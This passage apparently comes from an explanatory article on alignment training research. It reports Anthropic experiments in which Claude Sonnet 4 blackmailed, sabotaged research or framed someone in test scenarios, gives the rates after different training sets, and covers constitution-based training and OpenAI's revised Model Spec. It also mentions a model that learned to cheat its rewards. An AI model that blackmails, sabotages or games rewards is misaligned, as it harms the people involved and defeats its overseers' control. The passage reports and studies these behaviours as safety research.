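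The researchers concluded that feedback training hadn't encouraged the blackmail. Nearly all the safety training had covered ordinary chat, so when the model could act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

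They tried several sets of training examples on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
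| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because training on some 10,000 examples of resisting almost the same temptation removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Selecting examples with the reward model the company used for RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model's scores were a poor measure of conduct in such situations.

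The advice examples are better evidence of a change in values than the artificial temptations, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so a model can't do well on the tests by copying the examples. The model trained on the advice examples also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas models trained on the artificial temptations improved mainly on tests that resembled their training examples.

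It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. The researchers got answers with ethical reasoning by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective instructions told it to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so the better answers may have differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained. With the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, so merely discussing ethical dilemmas achieves little.

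Anthropic's constitution now describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues also generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a base model on both as if they were ordinary pretraining text. This training, followed by some general fine-tuning on conversations, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

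This experiment also tested separately whether models knew the constitution, stated its values and acted on them. Models that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less, which suggests that they hadn't merely memorised it. But reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the answers to open questions, and the researchers don't fully understand why. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

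Kutasov's team then ran reinforcement learning for harmlessness on several versions of a smaller model. The versions that had trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage, and their behavior improved further. As in Bhatia's experiments, later training preserved tendencies that an earlier stage had established.

Feedback still had an effect of its own. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their usual harmlessness exercises. The tools were useless for the task, and a person was always present in the conversation. Even so, conduct in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster than with the plain exercises. The gain was small, but it shows that what a model learns about conduct from feedback depends on how varied the prompts are.

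Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models. Claude Opus 4.5, which the company trained with these methods, never blackmailed in the current tests, but the researchers say they can't rule out that it would do harm in other situations. They also don't claim that teaching principles would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. Giving a model this training and then putting it through the 80 environments that produced Hacker-Opus would be a hard test of whether it keeps those principles, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

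OpenAI has also moved towards principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganises the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's stated reason is that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

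There are no measured results from OpenAI to compare with Anthropic's. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once.

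That objection matters if OpenAI trains on such examples. When a user wants help emptying a grandmother's bank account, harm minimisation, honesty and care are all reasons to refuse, so a model could learn the right answer whatever weight it gave to each. But respecting a person's choice conflicts with preventing harm when an experienced climber asks for help planning a dangerous solo route. A model can learn how to weigh one value against another only from examples where values conflict.
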